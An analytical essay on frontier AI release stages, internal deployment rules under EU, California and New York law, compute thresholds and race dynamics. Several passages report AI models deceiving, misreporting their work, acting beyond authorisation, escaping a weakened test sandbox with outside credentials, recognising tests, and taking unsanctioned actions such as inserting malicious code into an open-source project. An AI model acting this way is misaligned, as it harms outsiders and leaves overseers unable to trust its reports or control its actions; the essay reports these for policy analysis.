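Anthropic stated in a footnote that the restriction did not stem from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A forum post, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, took this to mean that the policy had failed to gate the release. One reader replied that the policy covers other dangers and that a limited release was a sensible response to a specific threat. The reply describes Anthropic's reasoning fairly, but the worry remains, because the decision to hold back a model Anthropic considered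 dangerous was left to its managers, and the written rules would apparently have allowed them to release it widely.

OpenAI instead mainly restricted what GPT-6 Astra would do. When the company paused parts of its work on Astra in August, it said it would eventually release the model, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported. On 3 September, two days after classifying Astra as Critical, OpenAI began rolling it out to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. This version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

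Astra's first stage, with selected organisations, lasted only days. Mythos Preview stayed at that stage for months, and Anthropic developed the Fable models before it offered similar abilities to the public. OpenAI could move faster because its refusals were ready at launch. That is defensible if the refusals work, but OpenAI can't have learned much in a few days about how well they would withstand millions of users.

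OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October, but shelved it because of how it behaved in internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking first. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that the model had overcome an earlier tendency to be lazy. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off. Training a model to give up less easily may also make it less willing to stop and ask, though the test results don't establish that this happened.

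Restricting functions would not have helped here. A classifier can block requests for attack code, but an agent that misreports its work may do so on any task. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This is reassuring for customers, but employees also need truthful reports from an agent, especially one working on the next model.

Anthropic's latest hold concerns misuse. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that some launches had slipped as a result, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quoted Amodei calling the delays "costly". Anthropic based the hold on its own judgement that its safeguards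 were not strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

Outsiders can't easily tell what the hold covers. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and so the products it was counting on for sales arrived on schedule. The hold may apply only to models stronger than these. Anthropic could settle this by saying how many models it is holding back and what its classifiers must achieve before it releases them.

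Anthropic has given up sales this way before. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race.

### "Preview", "experimental" and "not frontier"

A company can also make a release look like an early stage by labelling it as one. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. Developers and paying subscribers could use it at once, and within a week Google had opened it to people with free accounts. Google had not yet published a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations. It said that an experimental release was a limited way to gather feedback, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model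 became generally available. After considerable criticism, it published a short card on 16 April. Critics found the card thin and noted that it did not mention Google's safety framework.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it reports a model's safety testing. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. A month later, OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT for paying customers. It said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new kinds of input or output and was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a card. It also published some of GPT-4.1's safety scores on a web page.

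OpenAI had a better excuse than Google. If a company has carefully tested a stronger model, a weaker one is unlikely to bring a new dangerous ability, and outsiders can debate that claim. Google's explanation was that its model was "experimental", which described Google's intentions and made no difference to the people using it. But OpenAI's argument applies only to abilities. A model that is weaker overall can still deceive its users more often, so it needs its own behavioural tests, and customers have good reason to want the results.

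In 2026, a model's name was a poor guide to who could use it. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview" and did limit access to it. Anthropic dropped "Preview" from the names of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 but still released them only to small groups of vetted organisations. All three were far less widely available than Google's "experimental" model had been in its first week.

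Publication had improved, at least for the most prominent models. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, its first for a model it was not making generally available. It also published a card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra. The labs time these cards for customers, so the one for Mythos Preview appeared only after six weeks of internal use.

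If the duty to publish a safety report depended on who could use a model, a company would find it harder to avoid that duty through its choice of label for a release. For example, the report would be due once members of the public could sign up for the model. A trial with a few dozen testers could require a shorter report or none.

### What companies learn from use

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The company starts with limited access, monitors what happens, fixes problems and then expands access. It cites its long-running model as an example, but only employees took part in that trial. The trial supports starting with a small, closely monitored release, but it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI should expand access after that.

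A small release can reveal a rare fault before it affects many users. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions. A company that runs 10,000 test sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the company then admits 1,000 users who each run 20 sessions a day, the chance of the fault appearing within two weeks is 94%, with about three cases expected. With 10 million such users, the company should expect 2,000 cases on the first day, before it has had time to review complaints.

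Staged release to vetted users reveals the risk of accidents much better than the risk of misuse. A bank that uses a model to check its own code will not try to attack a hospital with it, so months of good behaviour by vetted users reveal little about what criminals would do. The lab has to learn that from people it pays to attack its safeguards, or from a wider release.

Companies have another reason to learn from real use when models can recognise tests. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and studies of the model's internals.

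Staging may be unnecessary when a new model is only slightly better than one already on sale. Anyone who wants to misuse it could do nearly as much with the old one, and the delay would keep honest users from a better product. A company that tests its models well, resists attempts to get round its safeguards and watches for misuse would then gain little from a separate early stage. This argument is sound for many routine updates, but it assumes good testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with the help of an AI model, reports that outside testers have often had only days or a few weeks before a launch.

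It is also hard to say when a step is small. In Anthropic's test of whether a model can rediscover known security flaws, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. This can be described as a gain of 11 points on an already high score, or as a drop of about half in the share of flaws missed, from 21.7% to 10.4%. The second description fits better with Mozilla's experience. Several small steps can also add up to a large one without any of them seeming to justify a staged release. A company could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one it released in stages, instead of the last one it sold.

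The people who get a model first also get it before the company has repaired its faults. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping, so these are not rates for ordinary work, and part of the improvement may come from Mythos 5.2 treating the scenarios as tests. Still, the organisations that used Mythos 5 had a model much more prone to breaking out than the one released to those that waited. Project Glasswing had recruited organisations responsible for infrastructure that billions of people rely on. It was right to give them a defensive tool early, but a misbehaving agent could also do more harm in their systems than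 in most others.

Those organisations could at least weigh the risk and refuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users. This would be better than letting the company choose, because a board could pick a wider range of users than the company would, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

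Asking users whether they are ready for a model would not protect people who never asked for access. According to Axios, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Volunteers often maintain such projects, and a release board would not consult them about whether they were ready.

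## When legal duties begin

A company's legal duties depend on when it starts a large training run, how much computation the run takes, how staff use the model and when outsiders get access. The company can therefore have duties for a model that it calls "experimental" or keeps from customers for months. The European Union, California and New York attach different duties to these factors. None of their AI laws imposes a duty on a researcher who trains a small model to compare two data mixes.

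### Research before release in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has two broad exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before the company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

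Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free and labelled "experimental". Read alone, these provisions would seem to exempt all work before release, including the largest training run.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an earlier starting point. A model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", which may follow smaller experimental runs. If the model is in the Act's most capable class, general-purpose models with systemic risk, its provider must assess and reduce the risks throughout that lifecycle. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

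The lifecycle also includes everything the company later develops from the same pre-training run. An RL experiment on an Astra-class model would belong to that model's lifecycle even if it lasted an hour and the researchers discarded the result. This rule is sensible because the experiment uses all the abilities the model already has.

The Act might even have covered Internal Model 1, the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, if that model shared a pre-training run with one that OpenAI sells in Europe. OpenAI would have a much better argument that the Act did not apply if the model had its own pre-training run and OpenAI never meant to sell it.

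### The notification rule at 10^25 operations

Under the Act, the Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. Providers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep checking it during training.

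An estimate beforehand is important because a large cluster passes the threshold quickly. The guidelines offer this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed the run achieves. For one common chip, Nvidia's H100, the guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and assume that training achieves half of it. At that rate, 50,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in 4.7 days. A company that waited until then and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission would have used about 4 × 10^25 operations by the time it did so.

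The company doesn't need the Commission's permission to begin. It reports its compute estimate and the method it used. It can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, for instance by submitting benchmark forecasts based on scaling laws, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards, since the company still has to keep those safeguards working.

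These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission said it would enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

### Internal use under the AI Act

The Act is less clear about a model that only the company's own staff use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly limits the exemption to models without systemic risk.

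Kwon and Casper (2026) conclude in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in practical internal use. Staff usually connect such a model to tools and company data, which makes it part of an AI system, and the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". They would reserve the scientific exemption for work such as building models to study safety, not for a model that speeds up commercial development.

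This reading is plausible, but its key boundaries remain untested. It also depends on the system being used in the EU. A company whose staff use an unreleased model only in California could reasonably argue that the Act doesn't apply.

### What the Code of Practice adds during development

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and changes in its training compute, inference compute or access to tools can require a new evaluation. They must report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model.

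The detailed model report is due only when the company places the model on the market. Charnock and colleagues note that the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Regulators may therefore learn about internal use only after it has gone on for months.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, based mainly on the Code, that illustrates what a company might do before release. METR does not present it as ideal. Risk assessment starts with pre-training, and the company runs lighter tests:

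- at each doubling of effective compute
- after each later phase of training
- before new teams get access
- before the model gets new tools or runs significant internal operations

A full assessment follows before release. Most of these tests depend on what the model can do or reach, so they could catch a problem that a release review would find too late. A weakness of the doubling rule is that it can leave a long gap between tests late in training. If a 90-day run goes at a steady pace and the company tests the model on the last day, the previous test would have been on day 45, with half of the training taking place between the two.

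### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025) gave 1 January 2026 as the likely start date for the act's key provisions. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the act's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

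Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, and "deploy" means making it available to a third party. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover risks "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models".

These developers also review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and every quarter they send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. California therefore regulates internal use explicitly, though the public reports it requires are about release.

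New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use, according to Kwon and Casper. It also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and to renew the registration every two years. This duty begins before training, but it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

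New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026, according to WXXI News, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), and Mondaq, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Kwon and Casper described the act in January 2026, before New York had finalised it, so some details may have changed.

The table compares the laws by stage. The EU column applies to a model with systemic risk that the company intends to sell in Europe, and the state columns apply to the largest developers.

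| Stage | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments on new models | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Start of a large training run | Notify the Commission if the total will exceed 10^25; begin assessing risks | No separate report for the run | Register before developing a frontier model |
| Internal use | Continue assessing risks | Review risks before extensive use; send quarterly summaries | Same as California |
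| Release | Model report and documentation | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Serious incident | Report at any point in the lifecycle | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |

Illinois has a separate frontier AI measure, SB 315, which the table leaves out.

### Counting the compute of 500 experiments

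Imagine that a company trains 500 experimental models from scratch, using 2 × 10^22 operations on each. The guidelines estimate training compute as about 6 × parameters × tokens, so each model could have 11 billion parameters and learn from about 300 billion tokens. The total is:

500 × 2 × 10^22 = 10^25

No single model comes near 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Each is below 10^23, the Commission's rough guide to when a model counts as general-purpose, so the company has nothing to notify.

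The compute used in the experiments still doesn't count toward the threshold if the company uses what it learned to design a large model. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research as an example. If the experiments take 10^25 operations and the large run takes 9 × 10^24, the whole project uses 1.9 × 10^25, but the model remains below the threshold.

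The answer changes if the company reuses the weights. If each of the 500 runs had continued training the same model, that model alone would have taken 10^25 operations, and any further training would put it over the threshold. The main rules are:

| Use of compute | Does the EU count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and RL that update the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the company discards | Yes |
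| Training earlier weights that the company builds into the model | Yes |
| Experiments that contribute only knowledge | No |
| Evaluations and attacks on the model to test its safeguards | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |

Leaving out experiments makes sense, because 500 weak models are no more capable than one of them. Excluding teacher models is harder to defend, because a student model can gain much of its ability from a teacher that took far more compute to train. The compute used to generate private training data with the teacher does count, but it may be small compared with the compute used to train the teacher.

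Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. California doesn't add together the compute of separate models, and even if it did, the 500 experiments would total only a tenth of its threshold. New York's RAISE Act also regulates individual frontier models, so the company's total compute shouldn't matter there either.

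If Kaplan's figures for Anthropic include all the training compute that SB 53 counts, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, regardless of their capabilities. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover more of them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

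### Gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws, including uncertainty about what the laws cover. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, which could depend on how long staff use a model, how many of them use it, or how much the company relies on it. A model can go from occasional trials to essential work without anyone making a clear decision to deploy it.

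Models also change between assessments, and the company largely decides which changes are important enough to trigger a new one. If it ignores any update that improves a model's performance by less than 5%, it could make 20 updates of 3% each and improve performance by 81% (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81) without a new assessment. The company may eventually report this in its quarterly summary, but neither state requires the test data behind the summary.

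Regulators may still not know that a model exists. They need information about a model to establish that a law covers it, but often can't demand that information until they have established that it does. New York's register will list the companies that develop frontier models, but not the models their staff are using. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. Neither state gives its officials an independent way to verify a company's summary.

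Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code all require reports on the risks of internal use, and they propose a single standard that would satisfy all three. A company would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, instead of waiting for the end of a quarter. Kwon and Casper, by contrast, expect EU regulators to receive mainly a high-level framework for a model that stays inside the company. The proposed standard would be useful under either reading.

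Kwon and Casper also discuss basing duties on what a model does, such as performing work the company relies on or accessing sensitive infrastructure. This test fits the risk well, but officials would have to trust the company's description. A threshold for the total compute spent running a model would be easier to verify, though a model can do serious harm with very little use. A law could impose duties once a model met either test, which would make them harder to avoid.

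### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of these laws. It serves as the company's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code.

The legal framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*. Severe harm under the legal framework includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can apply to a dangerous model that took relatively little compute to train.

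OpenAI describes its coverage of internal models narrowly. The legal framework's risk process applies to models that outsiders can use, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model circumvents the controls on it. SB 53 lists circumventing oversight as only one example of the risks from internal use. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would create a risk from internal use even if the model evaded no controls. OpenAI may deal with that risk under other policies, but its description doesn't clearly include it.

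OpenAI also writes that it may approve a model for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)" if the remaining risk is acceptable. The process can therefore apply before release, but OpenAI doesn't specify which internal models must go through it, so a regulator could not tell from the framework whether it would have covered Internal Model 1.

### The case for exempting research

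The European Union explains in the recital on research that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. It applies the same reasoning to research aimed at a product, until the product reaches the market. Before then there are no customers to protect, and most experiments never lead to a product. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that poorly designed rules on internal use could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

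Small groups would find the paperwork hardest. The Commission revised its 10^23 guide after public consultation because it decided that several of the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative. Academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research. California also focused on the largest developers, but its legislature accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

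The objection is that risk depends on what a model can do and what it can reach, and neither changes when a company calls its work research. The fact that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test did not make Hugging Face any safer. The EU's exception for real-world testing might not have applied, since OpenAI meant to keep the agents in a sandbox. Kwon and Casper argue that a company that already has to manage the risks of the models it sells should meet the same requirements when it uses comparable models internally.

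This objection is persuasive for frontier models but doesn't justify regulating all research. A university group with an 11-billion-parameter model has a strong case for being exempt, but a company that gives an Astra-class agent tools and lets it run for days has a much weaker one, since it can afford the assessment and outsiders bear part of the risk. The EU guidelines come close to this distinction by treating later experiments as part of the lifecycle of the model they start from. The guidelines are least certain to work when a company trains a powerful model only for its own research.

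Lawmakers could close that gap by ending the exemption once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to sell it. The company would have to test the model before claiming the exemption. A frontier company already runs such tests, but a university group that downloads a strong open-weight model may not be able to afford them. The group would need to rely on results from the original developer or a public testing institute.

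## How competition moves the boundaries between stages

If a law or a company's own policy requires checks on a model at one stage but not at another, the company can save time most easily at the unchecked stage. How badly a company wants to save time depends partly on how close its rivals are.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described this pressure with a small mathematical model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The fastest team wins, and the chance of a disaster depends only on how careful that team was. The model uses these variables:

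- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- c − s is the team's score, and the highest score wins.
- e is enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. To each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Precautions can lower a team's score by at most 1, so they affect the outcome less when µ is large and capabilities differ widely.

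Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both have chosen the same s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it gains the difference, se, each time it wins instead of losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/2. It has no reason to change s when the gain equals the cost:

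se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both took full precautions, each could expect 1/2, so an agreement to do so would benefit both, although either team could still gain by secretly breaking it.

Risk also depends on what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everything, the stronger team always wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, again up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

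| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, or when it leads and knows its rival is close. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. With five teams, the figures in the first row rise to 80%, 83% and 83%.

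The result for the leader, s = Δ/e, is the most useful one for AI companies because it means a team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay like Anthropic's uses up half its lead.

### How AI companies differ from the model

Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI companies, so its percentages aren't forecasts. The race in the model ends when one team wins, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other and both still have customers. Losing one round is therefore less damaging than the model assumes, but the competitive pressure returns with every new AI model.

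A team that is behind can also do serious harm before anyone wins, but in the model only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and companies with weaker models had break-ins too.

The model also has no courts, regulators or customers, and teams choose their safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a fuller version could let enmity vary between teams, make information uncertain or have the race unfold over time.

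Amodei argues that safety does not always slow a team down, because it can also attract staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about the practice's importance.

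Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators suggests that companies sometimes compete on safety. But the access evaluators later got fell short of that promise, so a company can apparently get some of the credit for a safety practice before fully adopting it. Amodei considers the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

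### Pressure on the unreviewed stage

The model has a single safety level, s, for the whole project. A simple extension, which isn't in the paper, splits it into precautions before release, a, and precautions at release, b, so that s = a + b. Each can be at most 0.5. With µ and e both at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two teams again each choose s = 0.5, perhaps with 0.25 at each stage.

Suppose a law requires full precautions at release, so that b must be 0.5. The teams still want a total of 0.5, so they reduce a, their precautions during training and testing, to zero. The chance of disaster stays at 50%. The law would lower the overall risk only if it covered both stages or required more precautions than the total the teams would have chosen.

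The result could be worse in practice, because the extension assumes that precautions at one stage can replace those at another. A classifier that blocks customers' requests does not contain an agent in training, so a company that moved its effort from the sandbox to the classifier would become more dangerous to outsiders during research, even if it spent as much on safety as before.

Some of what companies did in 2026 fits this pattern. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most customers while its own researchers used it. OpenAI did not use its customer safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Each company also had a good reason unrelated to avoiding review. There is no public evidence that either company moved work to another stage to avoid a review, so the extension is more useful for deciding where to look than for explaining what happened.

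### Less time for testing

Competition can also shorten a review that still officially takes place. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some people testing o3 had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

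OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made the same case a few days after the Financial Times report. The company had built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model updates, and still planned "deep dives" by experts to check that the tests measured the right things. Automation is a fair answer for tests that a computer can run and score, but a weaker one for abilities that take a skilled person two months to find, because running a known test faster does not help anyone think of a new one.

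Comparable figures for 2026 are hard to find, and the available evidence is mixed. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had added a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra, which is an extra gate at an earlier stage than release. But the first stage of Astra's release lasted only days.

Faster development adds to the pressure even if rivals do nothing new. Suppose a model takes 12 weeks to develop and four weeks to test, so testing is 25% of the cycle. If AI assistance halves development to six weeks and testing still takes four, testing becomes 40% of the cycle, and managers looking to save time will naturally look at it.

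*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each company publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check it. These figures would be much more useful than occasional leaks from testers. A company could still count idle waiting as checking, so it would help to publish the hours of work as well as the dates.

### Rules that depend on rivals

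The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
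4. It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

This makes some sense, because if criminals can already get a dangerous ability from an unprotected model, blocking it in a second model prevents less harm and may leave honest users worse off. But the second model may be cheaper, easier to use or better at combining that ability with others. The condition on overall risk should cover such cases if OpenAI assesses it honestly, and public acknowledgement at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

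The clause applies when a rival releases a model, which outsiders can see. It doesn't mention a rival that trains or internally uses a dangerous model with poor safeguards. This limit is sensible, since a company could otherwise relax its rules because of rumours. A more serious worry is that if several companies had such a clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to reduce their safeguards to slightly above the reckless company's level.

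Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

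This closely resembles the leader's rule in the race model, s = Δ/e, under which a team without a lead takes no precautions. The argument reasonably describes what one company can achieve by pausing. But as a rule to follow, it protects least in a close race, when protection is most needed because every company is most tempted to cut corners. It also leaves out harm that a pause would prevent directly. If a company's agents are breaking into other people's computers, stopping them helps the victims whatever competitors do.

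Anthropic has since gone further than its policy seems to require. It delayed its next pre-training run in November, although Amodei described the leading companies as only a few months apart. Outsiders can welcome the delay and still prefer the old pledge, because a company can reverse a voluntary delay more easily than a published rule.

### Dates, contracts and shareholders

A race can also make a company commit to a training run before it has the evidence to justify it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want companies to record the earlier ones that made it inevitable. These include choices about the training environments, the tests, and which incidents to classify as minor.

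Computing contracts add to the pressure to keep to a schedule. The Information estimated that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, a figure cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic has to pay whether or not a new model is ready, and it needs new models to earn the money. Its stock market listing in November was the largest on record, but the $81 billion that ABC News reported it raised is less than a sixth of the $517 billion. Spread evenly over five years, the payments would be about $12 billion every six weeks.

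Other companies have made similar promises to investors. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave a three-word endorsement of Amodei's September essay on slowing down. A company that has raised money to move fast can still slow down, but it then has to explain the change to its investors.

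Competitive pressures are hard to separate from ordinary business planning. Any company that builds something expensive sets dates and signs contracts, and a deadline can push staff to finish safety work or to skip it. The risk arises when a company sets a deadline before deciding what evidence would justify missing it.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

Despite these pressures, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted costly delays in 2026. Anthropic postponed a start date and also reassigned staff. Constantin reported that it had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. Moving people is better evidence of change than a statement of intent, because they can no longer spend that time on the next model.

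Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45 on 30 November, the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, which suggests that markets don't always punish caution.

But one day's price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public only 11 days earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. They were back at $91.88 by the last close before the announcement, so they had already risen more than 10% from their low without this news.

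The delay wasn't entirely new, since Anthropic's prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month. The essay announcing it also proposed legislation, and Infocom noted that OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later. Investors may have expected new rules to protect the leading companies from competition, or taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic's next model would be very powerful. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had seen even the September essay as marketing for the listing. A better test would compare many delay announcements, subtract overall market movement, and check whether the effect lasted, but there have been too few delays to do this.

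Google seems to have gone in the other direction. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counted four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin reports that a day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. Releases are an imperfect measure of pace because they reflect training done months earlier, but nothing here suggests that Google slowed down. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had said in September that the direction of Amodei's proposal was right.

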